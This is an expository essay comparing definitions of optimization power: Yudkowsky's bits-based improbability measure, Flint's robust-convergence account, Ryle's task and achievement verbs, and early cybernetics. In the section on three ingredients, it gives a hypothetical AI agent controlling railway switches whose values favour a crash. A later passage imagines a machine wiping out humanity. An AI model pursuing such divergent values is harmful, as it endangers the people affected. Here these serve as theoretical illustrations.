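# Success-based definitions of optimization power

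## What it means to define optimization by its results

Optimization is the process of moving things towards outcomes that rank high by some standard. Engineers optimize an engine for fuel economy, and a chess program optimizes its moves for winning. Theorists of intelligence and agency use the word more broadly, for anything that steers the world towards a narrow range of outcomes, and they disagree about what makes something an optimizer. On a *success-based definition*, whether a thing optimizes, or how much, depends on the results it reaches or would reach. The amount is usually called *optimization power*. These definitions have what one can call *built-in efficacy*, meaning that being effective is part of being an optimizer, so "a powerful optimizer that fails" comes close to a contradiction. Other definitions look at what goes on inside a system, or explain its success by several separate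 causes.

### A strong player who loses

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines Garry Kasparov playing chess against "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not in the running for world champion. An onlooker who plays far worse than either of them cannot tell their levels apart, and would make the same guess about the next move whichever of them was to play. Yudkowsky argues that when the onlooker believes Kasparov is the better player, the onlooker is predicting that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions that count as wins for Kasparov. The more probability the onlooker puts on those positions, the better a player the onlooker takes Kasparov to be.

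Suppose the forecast comes true and Mr. G loses, even though he prepared for weeks, thought hard for five hours and found some difficult defensive moves. Was he optimizing, and how strongly?

If optimization is defined by results, Mr. G showed none in his game against Kasparov. He wanted a win and would have settled for a draw, but he lost, as a beginner moving pieces at random would have. If optimization is defined by the process of choosing moves, Mr. G was optimizing, because he compared moves, rejected the bad ones and played the best that remained, just as Kasparov did. It would be odd if this activity stopped being optimization because the opponent was better at it.

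One could also take a middle position and judge Mr. G by his results in many games against many opponents, with this game as only a small part of the record. He would beat nearly everyone else alive, so the verdict would be more lenient, though still based on success. Yudkowsky's account of "better player" is closer to this than to a verdict on a single game, because a forecast of wins can be sound even if the player loses a particular game.

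### Three ingredients

Defining optimization by its results requires a set of possible outcomes, a ranking of them, and a standard of comparison.

The outcomes might be every legal final position on the board, or just win, draw and loss. The ranking can be a *preference ordering*, which puts outcomes in order from worse to better without stating how much better. Some definitions need more and assign a number to each outcome. The standard of comparison is needed because a good outcome that would have happened anyway is no sign of optimization. One option is to compare the result with a *baseline distribution*, the probabilities that outcomes would have without optimization. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, asks how improbable a result at least as good would be "in the absence of optimization". The other option is to consider where the system could have started. A marble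 at rest at the bottom of a bowl is notable only because it would have ended there from any point on the sides.

Each choice changes Mr. G's score, even though Mr. G himself stays the same. If the only outcomes are win, draw and loss, and the baseline is a random mover, his loss scores nothing. If losses are also ranked by how long the loser held out, the same game scores very well, because Kasparov would beat a random mover quickly. If the baseline is instead an average grandmaster, the long defence is ordinary. Yudkowsky describes the same effect in people's opinions of machines. People give a machine little credit for a solution that looks obvious to a human, even if a chimpanzee would struggle to find it, because they implicitly use human competence as the baseline.

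A recent definition has all three ingredients in plain view. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, start with a set of world states, a function $g$ that gives each state a value, and an initial probability distribution $p$ in which every state has some chance. An optimizer, for them, is a rule that takes these together with a number $k \geq 0$, the optimizing power, and returns a new distribution over states. The rule must meet certain conditions. At $k=0$ the distribution stays as it was. Raising $k$ never lowers the expected value of $g$. And as $k$ grows without limit, the probability of ending close to the best attainable value goes to one. Their main example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which for a finite set of states is

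$$\Omega_k(g,p)(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}}.$$

The rule multiplies each state's initial probability by $e^{k g(x)}$, where $k$ is the optimizing power, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. Suppose a win has value 1, any other result has value 0, and an unaided player has one chance in a million of beating Kasparov. Optimizing power of 10 raises the chance of a win to about 2 per cent, and power of 20 raises it to 99.8 per cent. A weak optimizer can therefore still lose nearly every game. But any positive power improves its chances, and enough power makes a win almost certain, however poor the starting odds. Both results follow from the definition of $k$ rather than from evidence about chess players or machines.

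Cross and colleagues define success as requiring both a high probability of a near-best outcome and an expected value that approaches its maximum. When values are bounded, the two conditions are equivalent. When values have no upper limit, a system could raise its expected value by pursuing ever more valuable but less likely outcomes, and end up with nothing almost every time. They did not want to call that optimizing, so they kept both conditions.

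Success here means success by the ranking used in the definition, which need not be one that anyone else would endorse. In an example from the same paper, an artificial agent controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. People assign a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, lower values to one or the other turning, and 0 to both turning, which causes a crash. The agent assigns the same values to the first three states but assigns 1 to the crash. The more optimizing power the agent has, the more probable the crash becomes, which counts as success under the definition.

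### Success in the concept and success as a measurement

Nearly everyone considers results when judging a system's optimization power, but they disagree about whether a bad result settles the question.

Goal-directedness is a concept related to optimization power that some authors define by success and others do not. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. In one of their tasks, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, after measuring the blocks with a noisy instrument. A model that is bad at estimating heights will often pick the wrong blocks, but they point out that it can still be fully goal-directed if it does its best with the ability it has. The researchers record the towers' heights, but a short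 tower could be due to either a lack of ability or a failure to use it, so they test height estimation separately to tell which. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also warns that consistent failure may reflect limited capability and not an absence of goal-directed behaviour.

Cross and colleagues define optimizing power by results, so for a fixed target and starting distribution, a Boltzmann optimizer that wins less often has less power by definition. Poor eyesight or a slow processor may explain why it has less power, but it cannot have had plenty of power that failed to help it win.

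### Task verbs and achievement verbs

Philosophers drew this distinction long before anyone applied it to machines. In *The Concept of Mind*, Gilbert Ryle (1949) separated verbs that name tasks, such as running, looking and treating a patient, from verbs that name achievements, such as winning, seeing and curing. Someone can run a race without winning it, whereas "she won but did not succeed" contradicts itself, at least if success means success in the race.

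According to Ryle, when we use an achievement verb, we assert that some state of affairs holds beyond the performance of the task. To win, a runner must run, and the rivals must reach the tape later. To cure a patient, a doctor must treat the patient, and the patient must be well again. So even a full account of someone's efforts does not show whether they succeeded. It also follows that attributing an achievement to luck always makes sense, even when it is false. A random jolt may repair a clock, and the first thrust of the spade may turn up the treasure.

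Adverbs can help distinguish achieving something from attempting it. A doctor can treat someone assiduously but cannot cure someone assiduously, and an archer can aim in vain but cannot hit the target in vain. Some achievements in Ryle's sense, such as keeping a secret or holding an enemy at bay, can last for years. Similarly, some success-based definitions concern reaching a good outcome, while others concern maintaining one despite disturbances.

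Ryle drew the distinction to clear up a confusion about knowing and seeing. Nobody can know something that is false, or see a hawk that is not there. Some philosophers had taken this to show that knowing and seeing are special operations of the mind, immune to error. Ryle replied that one might as well infer that there are "temporarily infallible marksmen" because nobody can hit the bull's eye and miss it with the same shot. The impossibility comes from the meaning of the verb, not from the marksman. If "optimize" is also an achievement verb, "optimizers get results" would be true by definition, as "winners come first" is, and would give no reason to expect that any given machine will get results.

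### How people already use the word

Ordinary speech uses "optimize" as both a task verb and an achievement verb. "She spent a week carefully optimizing the timetable" sounds natural, and "carefully" is one of the adverbs that Ryle reserved for tasks. But "She optimized the timetable and it came out worse" sounds ironic, which suggests that optimizing is an achievement.

Computer science mostly defines optimization by the task rather than the result. An optimization problem consists of a function to minimize or maximize and a set of permitted solutions, and an optimization algorithm is a procedure for attacking such a problem. Boyd and Vandenberghe ask in *Convex Optimization* whether such problems can be solved and answer "generally, no", with an exception for convex problems. A common approach to the rest is a local method, which starts from an initial guess and finds the best point near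 it. Local methods can handle very large problems, including training neural networks, but they don't show how far the point they found is from the best one overall. A local method that runs for a week and stops far from the best solution is still an optimization algorithm under this definition.

Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, are an even clearer case. Allen and Cocke, two researchers at IBM, catalogued the "optimizing transformations" that a compiler can apply. In loop unrolling, for example, the compiler rewrites a hundred passes of one addition each as fifty passes of two, which halves the counting and testing but uses more memory for instructions. Another transformation moves a calculation from a part of the program that runs often to one that runs rarely. The compiler often has to estimate which part is which, and a wrong estimate may gain nothing.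 Allen and Cocke therefore called "optimization" a misnomer, since it is not generally clear that a given transformation improves the program at all, and proposed "amelioration" as more correct. But to ameliorate something is to make it better, so their replacement also implies success, though by a lower standard.

Ryle explained this sort of drift by noting that people often use an achievement verb for the corresponding task when success is likely, as when a doctor boasts of curing a patient who then fails to recover. "Optimize" seems to have acquired its task sense this way and kept it. The achievement sense survives in the participle "optimized". Yudkowsky (2008) remarks in *Optimization* that a Toyota Corolla is not optimal, since faster and safer cars are possible, but that it is optimized, since almost no other arrangement of its atoms would be a car. An achievement verb can therefore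 allow for degrees, and defining optimization by success does not require the best possible outcome. Both senses are accepted usage, so an author has to choose one and keep to it.

### Four positions

The main proposals fall into four groups. On Yudkowsky's improbable-result view, a system has optimization power to the extent that it reaches an outcome that would have been very unlikely without optimization. On the robust-convergence view, a whole physical system optimizes if it tends towards a small set of states from a larger set of starting states, even when disturbed. On the internal-process view, which Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) take in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a system is an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it, regardless of the result.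 On the separate-factors view, to which the study of block towers belongs, success depends jointly on a system's aims, abilities and circumstances, which should be measured separately.

The definitions disagree about whether something can optimize and still fail, and whether it can succeed by luck without optimizing. Mr. G's defeat is the easiest way to see this disagreement. They also disagree about credit, since a win depends on the opponent as well as the player, and the circumstances may deserve some of the credit that a definition gives the system. Ryle's marksmen raise another problem, which is that if optimization power is just a record of success, it is unclear how citing that power could explain the success. The answer affects arguments that a powerful AI would get what it aims at, because some definitions build that conclusion into the word "powerful", while others require separate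 evidence for it.

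## Optimization as the improbability of the result

Yudkowsky published his measure of optimization power in two blog posts in September and October 2008. To score a result, one first ranks all the possible outcomes by the preference ordering of whatever is doing the optimizing. One then takes the outcome that came about, together with every outcome that ranks at least as high, and adds up their baseline probabilities. The sum is the chance of doing that well without any optimization. Optimization power is the negative base-2 logarithm of this sum, which gives a figure in bits:

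$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y \succeq x} p(y)$$

Here $x$ is the outcome reached, $p(y)$ is the baseline probability of an outcome $y$, and $y \succeq x$ means that $y$ ranks at least as high as $x$. If the outcomes form a continuous range, an integral replaces the sum.

Suppose there are eight possible states, numbered 0 to 7 and equally likely at baseline, and a process whose preference ordering ranks higher numbers first. If the process reaches state 7, only one of the eight states is at least as good, so it scores $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If it reaches state 6, two states are at least as good, so it scores $\log_2 (8/2) = 2$ bits. State 4 scores 1 bit because half the states are at least as good, and state 0 scores 0 bits because all of them are.

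Each extra bit means that a random try is half as likely to match the result. In Yudkowsky's summary of the idea, last edited in May 2026, a result that would take a million random tries to match has 19.9 bits. Logarithms keep the figures manageable, because the improbabilities soon become enormous. *Measuring Optimization Power* points out that anyone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

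The sum includes the better outcomes because an outcome's improbability alone is a poor measure of optimization. Any sequence of thirty coin flips has about a one-in-a-billion chance. If the aim is to get as many heads as possible, thirty heads score 30 bits, while a sequence with fifteen heads scores less than one bit because more than half of all sequences do as well or better.

The measure depends only on how the outcomes are ranked. If state 7 became ten trillion times as valuable as state 6, reaching it would still score 3 bits. Yudkowsky (2008) explains in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* why the measure leaves out values. Adding 3 to every value, or multiplying every value by 5, does not change the preferences they describe, so average value cannot be used to compare minds that want different things. Because values are left out, the number of bits does not reflect how much is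 at stake. In Yudkowsky's example, a single switch decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. If both positions are equally likely, setting the switch correctly scores one bit.

Bits from independent tasks add up, at least in simple cases. If a process reaches the best of four equally likely states in one task and the best of eight in another, the targets have probabilities 1/4 and 1/8, for 2 bits and 3 bits. The joint target has probability 1/32, for 5 bits. The addition can fail when a good result in one task makes up for a poor one in the other. Suppose two tasks each have eight equally likely states, numbered 0 to 7 from worst to best, and a process reaches state 6 in both, for 2 bits each. If pairs of results are ranked by their total, a 5 and a 7 are as good as two 6s, and six of the 64 possible pairs match or beat the one it reached. The joint score is then about 3.4 bits instead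 of 4.

Nobody can calculate optimization power for most real problems, because nobody can list all the outcomes or work out their baseline probabilities. Yudkowsky accepts this and treats the measure as an ideal that practical methods approximate, much as statisticians treat exact Bayesian updating, the rule for revising probabilities based on evidence.

### Surprise as evidence

Yudkowsky's first argument for measuring results this way is that the score is also evidence of optimization. It measures how surprising an outcome would be if nothing were optimizing, so a very high score suggests that something was. This works even for an observer who does not know the final goal. Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery in space whose power cables are flexible superconductors, which carry large currents without loss. The cables solve the problem of moving electricity so well that an observer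 can conclude something optimized them, even without knowing what the electricity is for.

An improbable result is evidence of an optimizer of some kind, which need not be a designer. When Yudkowsky presented the idea to popular audiences, someone usually objected that creationists argue the same way, from the improbability of getting a rabbit by shaking a box of atoms. He replied that creationists are right about the improbability but overlook natural selection, which accumulates chance improvements over billions of years.

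A more serious difficulty is that the observer has to supply the preference ordering. After any thirty coin flips, an observer could claim that something wanted exactly that sequence, and the result would score 30 bits. Yudkowsky responds by assigning complicated preferences a very low prior probability. His example is the hypothesis that a lottery wanted 6-39-45-46-48-36 to win on 28 October 2008. The observer must also use some of the evidence to infer what the optimizer wants and how powerful it is, and only the remaining evidence can support the claim that an optimizer exists.

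One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* objected in the comments that the argument repeats the fallacy behind p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no real effect, and people often wrongly conclude from a small p-value that the effect is probably real. Yudkowsky's sum is likewise the probability of getting an outcome at least as good as the actual one if there is no optimization. To judge whether an optimizer is present, the commenter argued, one should compare the probability of the actual outcome without an optimizer to its probability with one. If we know that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone does that well only once in 1,024 tries.

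The eight states show that the commenter is right. State 6 has a baseline probability of 1/8, and reaching it scores 2 bits. If the only optimizer that might be present always reaches state 7, seeing state 6 rules it out. If that optimizer instead reaches state 6 half the time, seeing state 6 favours its presence by four to one. The same score can therefore be evidence for or against the optimizer's presence.

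How much harm this does depends on the size of the score. Suppose the outcomes are very finely graded, and an optimizer would be equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100 bits. It would then have a 1 in 100 chance of scoring between 10 and 11 bits, compared with 1 in 2,048 by chance alone, so such a result favours an optimizer by about 20 to 1. A result between 20 and 21 bits favours one by about 21,000 to 1, and results below about 6 bits count against one. The commenter allowed that the measure works if every number of bits is equally probable for an optimizer, and under that assumption each further bit doubles the odds in favour of one. Yudkowsky's claim that highly optimized results are strong evidence therefore holds in most cases where the score is very high, since it would fail only if such results were almost as improbable with an optimizer as by chance. For modest scores, we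 can conclude little from the number of bits without specifying what an optimizer would be expected to achieve.

The score still measures how small a target was hit, and the objection is only to using it as a test for whether anything was aiming at that target.

### Predicting the destination without the route

The second argument, from *Belief in Intelligence*, concerns prediction. Yudkowsky imagines visiting a distant city, where a local friend offers to drive him to the airport. He does not know the streets, so he cannot predict whether the friend will turn left, right or go straight at each junction. Yet he is confident, even before getting into the car, that they will arrive at the airport. He would have made the same prediction if the friend had lived in another part of the city, although every turn would have been different.

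Yudkowsky finds this remarkable because people usually predict by calculating forwards from the present, as astronomers do when they forecast the positions of the planets. The passenger does not need to know where the journey starts, but must know that the friend wants them to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city. Yudkowsky notes that knowing the city is a relation between the friend and the city, so the forecast depends on more than what is in the friend's head.

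This example shows why someone might want the definition to include success. A passenger who knows only that the driver is trying to reach the airport has little idea whether to expect to catch the plane. Calling the driver "good enough" is more useful because it is also a prediction that they will arrive. If the driver kept getting lost, the passenger would stop calling them good enough.

Several readers thought the situation less remarkable than Yudkowsky did. One compared it to a thermostat set to 20°C. The owner can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are inside. The temperature stays steady because the heating responds to whatever would otherwise change it. The commenter concluded that there is nothing mysterious about the airport either. That seems right, but it hardly counts against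 Yudkowsky, who only needs such forecasts to be reliable.

Another reader asked about pinball, where nobody can calculate the ball's path off the bumpers but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, even though gravity isn't intelligent. Yudkowsky's 2026 summary deals with a similar case, a ball rolling down a complicated mountain. One can predict the ball's path by following the slope at each point, allowing for momentum, until the ball gets stuck in a pit. It would be a mistake to assume that the ball will choose a route that avoids the pits. But it is useful to assume that Stockfish, a very strong chess program, will choose moves that lead to a win. Its moves make sense mainly because of the win they lead to later, and an opponent can foresee that win without foreseeing the moves.

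The summary describes optimization as "a viewpoint we take on a process", so whether a process counts as optimization depends partly on the observer. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that a mind powerful enough to model a human brain as a machine might have no need to think of humans as pursuing goals. For the rest of us, the gap between predicting an agent's results and predicting its actions tends to widen as the agent becomes more capable. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, remarks that the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov, could not have known exactly where it would move without being at least as good at chess. Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions by which a smarter-than-human system will achieve its objectives.

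Forecasts of this kind require knowing the optimizer's target as well as having confidence in its skill. A passenger who wrongly thinks the friend is driving to the airport will mispredict where they end up, however well the friend drives. According to *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, two minds that are very good at steering may head for different places, whereas two that are very good at prediction will tend to agree because there is only one world to predict.

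### Minds, genes and machines

The formula refers only to outcomes, a ranking and a baseline, not to anything inside the optimizer. Yudkowsky regards this as a strength because he can apply one measure to a chess player, a chess program and natural selection. Natural selection has no thoughts or plans, but it produces organisms that replicate far better than anything a random string of DNA would build. The measure can also cover groups. Yudkowsky prefers the term "optimization process" to "optimizer" partly because no single person can build a nuclear power plant, which takes an economy and a history of science.

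He makes the same point about artificial intelligence. If a machine broke into computer networks, built new technology and wiped out humanity, the outcome would be the same whether the machine was really intelligent or merely mechanical. Conversely, a machine with very little power to steer events could do little good or harm, whatever went on inside it. Results are therefore the natural thing to measure for someone who wants to know how much a system might affect the world.

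Separating what a thing does from how it does it is also useful in practice. Yudkowsky compares the Turing test, which a machine passes by being indistinguishable from a human in conversation, to a rule that anything indistinguishable from a bird must be able to fly. The rule is true but doesn't help anyone build an aeroplane. An engineer needs a measure of lift that applies to wings of any design, and Yudkowsky wants optimization power to play a similar role.

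The 2013 report is more cautious about definitions. Yudkowsky compares someone defining intelligence to an early scientist who asks why fire is hot and is then asked what fire is. The scientist should point at the bright, hot stuff coming out of the sticks. Answering "the release of phlogiston" would build a theory, in this case a false one, into the question. Similarly, Yudkowsky suggests that for some purposes intelligence is the stuff that comes out of brains and lets people play chess, price bonds and work out gravity from lights in the sky. He adds that his own formal definition is part of his theory of intelligence and that others may dispute it.

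Both definitions identify intelligence by its effects. Pointing to what brains have done leaves open what produced those effects and whether the same thing would work elsewhere, whereas the formula defines intelligence as the effect itself. Yudkowsky insists that a choice of definition cannot change physical reality. This applies to his own definition too, so calling a machine a powerful optimizer does not make it one.

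### Intelligence as efficient optimization

Raw optimization power does not account for the resources used, such as time and the number of attempts. One commenter noted that, without counting these, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search, which tries every possibility. Yudkowsky therefore defines intelligence as *efficient cross-domain optimization* rather than as optimization power, and builds up this definition in three steps in the 2013 report.

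The first step is optimization power itself, of which Deep Blue had a great deal on a chessboard.

The second step requires breadth. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue could only play chess. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about a tiger, which will follow a person who runs and wait beneath a tree for one who climbs, but cannot counter poisoned meat.

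The third step adds efficiency, which Yudkowsky needs mainly because natural selection is both powerful and broad. Natural selection took 3.85 billion years and, on his figures, some $10^{44}$ experiments to reach its present designs. He argues that human engineers with the same time and number of trials would produce something overwhelmingly better. He proposes to measure optimization power as before and divide it by the resources used. On this definition, natural selection has enormous optimization power but very little intelligence.

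Dividing bits by resources is the weakest part of the proposal, as Yudkowsky soon conceded. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* he compares a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations to one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Division gives them the same score, but he suspects that the second is much better designed. Comparing each mind with blind guessing supports his suspicion. Guessing needs about $2^{40}$ attempts, or roughly a trillion, to achieve 40 bits, so if each guess took one operation, the first mind would be doing no better than guessing. Achieving 80 bits by guessing would take about $10^{24}$ attempts, but the second mind needs only two trillion operations. The ratio can miss large differences in skill because bits are logarithmic and resources are not.

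Resources also come in different kinds, which makes them hard to total. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested borrowing the way economists relate a producer's output to its inputs. Yudkowsky replied that economists can compare unlike inputs because markets put prices on them, and that somebody still has to get the prices right. If a mind would give up two units of processing for one of memory, an observer cannot easily tell whether memory is worth twice as much or the mind is bad at using its processor. Yudkowsky admitted that dividing by total resources was "handwaving". He wrote that he might have to settle for ranking some minds above others when they did better with the same resources, without assigning numbers.

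A commenter named Toby raised another objection, that a less probable result can be easier to produce. Suppose the task is to output ten million binary digits so that no two neighbours differ. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a program of a few lines can do it almost instantly. If the digits must instead play as a pleasant song, far more strings qualify and success scores fewer bits, though the task is plainly harder.

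Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy because people immediately see the short program that solves it. The uniform string would be the harder target for a mind that could only try strings at random and learn whether each one passed. He would measure the difficulty people have in mind by how hard it is to find a program that solves the task. This defends the formula as a measure of the target's size, but it also implies that a target's size is different from how hard it is to hit. Dividing by resources makes the problem in Toby's case worse, since the short program scores nearly ten million bits with almost no effort. The program fails to count as highly intelligent only because the definition also requires breadth, and it can do nothing else.

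Dividing by the resources used removes one kind of unfair advantage. A search that runs for a year gets less credit than one that finds an equally good answer in a minute, and an efficient mind can rank above a wasteful one that achieves more in total. But this still measures success, now per unit of resources. A process that scores no bits still gets nothing after the division, however few resources it used or however clever its methods were. If only win, draw and loss count, Mr. G's defeat by Kasparov would score nothing per hour even if he had thought for five minutes instead of five hours. Judging him across many tasks makes a single defeat less important, because his other games and pursuits count too, but those are also judged by their results.

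In one of his requirements for a good definition, Yudkowsky looks beyond the results a system actually gets. He says the definition should not give a high score to something that could not build a wooden wagon "even if it wanted to, and had hands". Under this requirement, a mind without hands is judged by what it could achieve with them. But the formula for optimization power scores the outcome reached, so a mind without hands that builds no wagon gets no credit for the wagon it could have built.

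## Optimization as robust convergence on a target

Yudkowsky's formula scores only the outcome that occurred. Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, also defines optimization by results, but considers the results a system would reach from many starting points, including when something disturbs it along the way.

### The definition, clause by clause

Flint defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to evolve towards a certain set of states, the *target configuration set*, from anywhere in a larger set of states, the *basin of attraction*. It must keep this tendency despite perturbations along the way.

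The system is a whole physical arrangement, including what does the work and what it works on. In one of Flint's examples, a team of builders lives in a sealed chamber with food, power, materials and a blueprint. The basin of attraction contains every arrangement with living builders and usable materials, and the target configuration set contains every arrangement with a finished house that matches the blueprint. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day, but no house will appear if someone scrambles the chamber so thoroughly that no builders are left.

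Flint does not say how often, or how soon, a system must reach its target to have a "tendency" to do so. Every sealed chamber eventually runs out of power and decays, so no system counts as optimizing over a long enough period. To avoid this, Flint suggests either assuming an outside power source or setting a deadline.

The basin has to be larger than the target set. Otherwise a rock on a beach would qualify because its molecules stay together, and so would a bottle cap because the water stays in the bottle. If all states count equally, comparing the two sizes gives a score much like Yudkowsky's. If a process ends in state 7 from any of eight possible states, the target is one-eighth the size of the basin, and the score is 3 bits. The rock's target and basin are the same size, so its score is 0 bits.

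The last clause requires the system to recover from disturbances. On Flint's account, a satellite in orbit doesn't meet this requirement, because if something nudges it into a new orbit, it has no tendency to return to the old one.

### A ball, a robot and a billiard table

A ball in a valley is an optimizing system under this definition, since Flint does not require a mind. The ball can start anywhere on the slopes and will roll until it settles at the bottom, even if someone pushes it on the way down. The system is not very robust, though, because putting a barrier across the slope or turning the ball into a cube would stop it.

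If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the target is the same, but a capable robot can lift the ball over the barrier, so the system withstands many more kinds of disturbance. Flint therefore regards it as optimizing more strongly, and places the two systems on a continuous scale of *robustness*, which is how many aspects of a system one can disturb, and by how much, without changing where it ends up.

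The robot also makes the system fragile in new ways. Cutting a wire or flipping a single bit in its memory could disable the robot, while hardly any change that small would stop a ball from rolling downhill. A second, related scale is *duality*, or how clearly one can separate the part that optimizes from the part it acts on. The robot is easy to separate from the ball, but a tree is hard to divide this way, although it is also an optimizing system that grows towards its full size from a seed, a sapling or even a stump. Flint considers natural selection and DNA as candidates for the optimizing part and rejects both, because natural selection explains how the tree came to exist but does not drive its growth, and DNA can do nothing without the rest of the cell.

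The third scale is *retargetability*, or whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target while leaving it just as robust. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot push the ball to the top of the hill, but no change that small would make a ball rolling on its own end up somewhere else. The tree is in between, because growing leaves of a different shape would require the same genetic change in all its cells at once.

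Flint's main example of a system that does not optimize is a billiard table with the balls in motion. The balls eventually come to rest, but if someone moves one a few inches while they are still rolling, they will probably stop in a quite different arrangement. Flint concludes that the table has no target that it keeps returning to.

That conclusion depends on what counts as a target. If a state includes the speeds of the balls as well as their positions, "all balls at rest" is a tiny part of the possible states. The table reaches it from almost any starting state, and moving a ball does not prevent it. The table fails to qualify only if the target has to be a particular arrangement of balls.

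### How success enters the definition

On this definition, a single result, good or bad, does not determine whether something is an optimizing system. Thirty heads in thirty fair coin flips would score 30 bits on Yudkowsky's measure if heads were the aim, but the coin has no tendency towards heads. If an earthquake kills the builders, they were still part of an optimizing system before it struck.

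Under Flint's definition, a team whose houses always collapse is not even a poor optimizing system with a house as its target, because the definition has no category for poor ones. If the houses always collapse into similar heaps, the team may qualify as an optimizing system with rubble as its target. Similarly, if a fault reverses the goal of Flint's robot and it pushes the ball uphill, an engineer would say the robot is malfunctioning, but by Flint's definition it has become part of an optimizing system with a different target.

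Flint says that a system pushed beyond the edge of its basin "dies". If someone kicks a ball over the ridge into the next valley, the ball has left the set of states from which the definition requires it to converge, so it has not optimized badly. Flint applies the same idea to life on Earth, describing an existential catastrophe as life leaving its own basin.

Like other success-based definitions, this one builds in efficacy. A system tends to succeed within its basin by definition, and failures outside the basin do not count against it. The size of the basin still has to be discovered, and that is usually what people want to know about a machine. For example, knowing that a self-driving car reaches its destination from every state in its basin is of little use without knowing whether the basin includes icy roads.

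In the game Mr. G lost to Kasparov, the system consists of both players and the board, and from the usual opening position it tends towards a win for Kasparov. If Mr. G faces a weaker opponent, it tends towards a win for him. Neither fact settles whether Mr. G was optimizing against Kasparov, and Flint would not expect an answer, because the definition applies to whole systems. For the same reason, Flint declines to say whether a person's liver is an optimizer of their income.

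### Finding a square root

Flint's first example is a program that calculates the square root of 2 by gradient descent, a method that improves a guess by repeatedly moving it downhill on some function. The function here is $(x^2-2)^2$, which is zero at $\sqrt{2}$ and at $-\sqrt{2}$ and positive everywhere else. Its slope at $x$ is $4x(x^2-2)$. At each step the program multiplies the slope by a fixed step size and subtracts the result from the current guess. With a step size of 0.05, the rule is

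$$x \;\leftarrow\; x - 0.05 \cdot 4x(x^2-2) \;=\; x\,(1.4 - 0.2x^2).$$

If the first guess is 1, the next guesses are 1.2, 1.334, 1.393, 1.410, 1.413 and 1.414. Near the answer, each step removes about four-fifths of the remaining error. Starting from −1 gives the same guesses with a minus sign, and the program settles on $-\sqrt{2}$.

From a start of 3, the slope is so steep that the first step jumps past $\sqrt{2}$ and 0 to −1.2, and the program then converges to $-\sqrt{2}$. From a start of 4, it jumps to −7.2, then to about 65, then to about −54,000, and never comes back. The dividing line is at $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.46, where each step changes the sign of the guess but not its size.

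A few starting points within this limit lead to neither solution. At 0 the slope is zero, so the program stays there, even though 0 is a local peak of the function. From $\sqrt{7}$, about 2.65, the program jumps straight to 0 and gets stuck as well.

Whether this program is an optimizing system depends on which target and basin one picks:

| Target set | Proposed basin | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
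| $\sqrt{2}$ only | Numbers between 0 and $\sqrt{7}$ | Yes |
| $\sqrt{2}$ only | Numbers between $-\sqrt{12}$ and $\sqrt{12}$ | No: −1 and 3 lead to $-\sqrt{2}$ |
| $\sqrt{2}$ and $-\sqrt{2}$ | Numbers between $-\sqrt{12}$ and $\sqrt{12}$, except isolated points that lead to 0 | Yes |
| $\sqrt{2}$ and $-\sqrt{2}$ | All numbers | No: 4 leads away from both |

The code is identical in all four rows. A start of 3 is a failure if the user wanted the positive root, and a success if either root will do. A start of 4 counts against the program only if someone included it in the basin. Removing the failing starts from the basin always produces a "yes", so a user learns nothing from the claim that the program converges from everywhere in its basin until they know what the basin is.

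Flint overstates the basin of the essay's own version of the program, taking it to be every number the computer can represent. Flint rightly points out that the program is unusual in correcting itself if someone overwrites a central variable while it is running, when most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. However, the essay's code uses a step size of 0.001, which makes the rule $x(1.008-0.004x^2)$ and puts the limit at about 22.4. If someone overwrites the guess with 23, it moves to about −25.5, then to about 41, and keeps growing in magnitude. Negative guesses within the limit mostly lead to the negative root.

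### Earlier accounts of purpose

Scientists and philosophers had tried to define purpose in a similar way decades earlier. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) described purposeful behaviour as directed towards a goal, meaning a final condition that the behaving thing reaches in relation to another object or event. They argued that such behaviour requires negative feedback, in which signals from the goal restrain movements that would otherwise overshoot it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The paper was central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines.

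Rosenblueth and colleagues treated failure more leniently than Flint did. They discussed patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient tries to lift a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. They compared this to a machine with badly damped feedback. The patient has a purpose but does not fulfil it because the feedback is faulty. On Flint's definition, the patient and the glass would not be an optimizing system with a drink as its target.

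The idea of a final condition was controversial. The philosopher Richard Taylor criticized it, and Rosenblueth and Wiener complained in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that he objected to almost everything in their paper.

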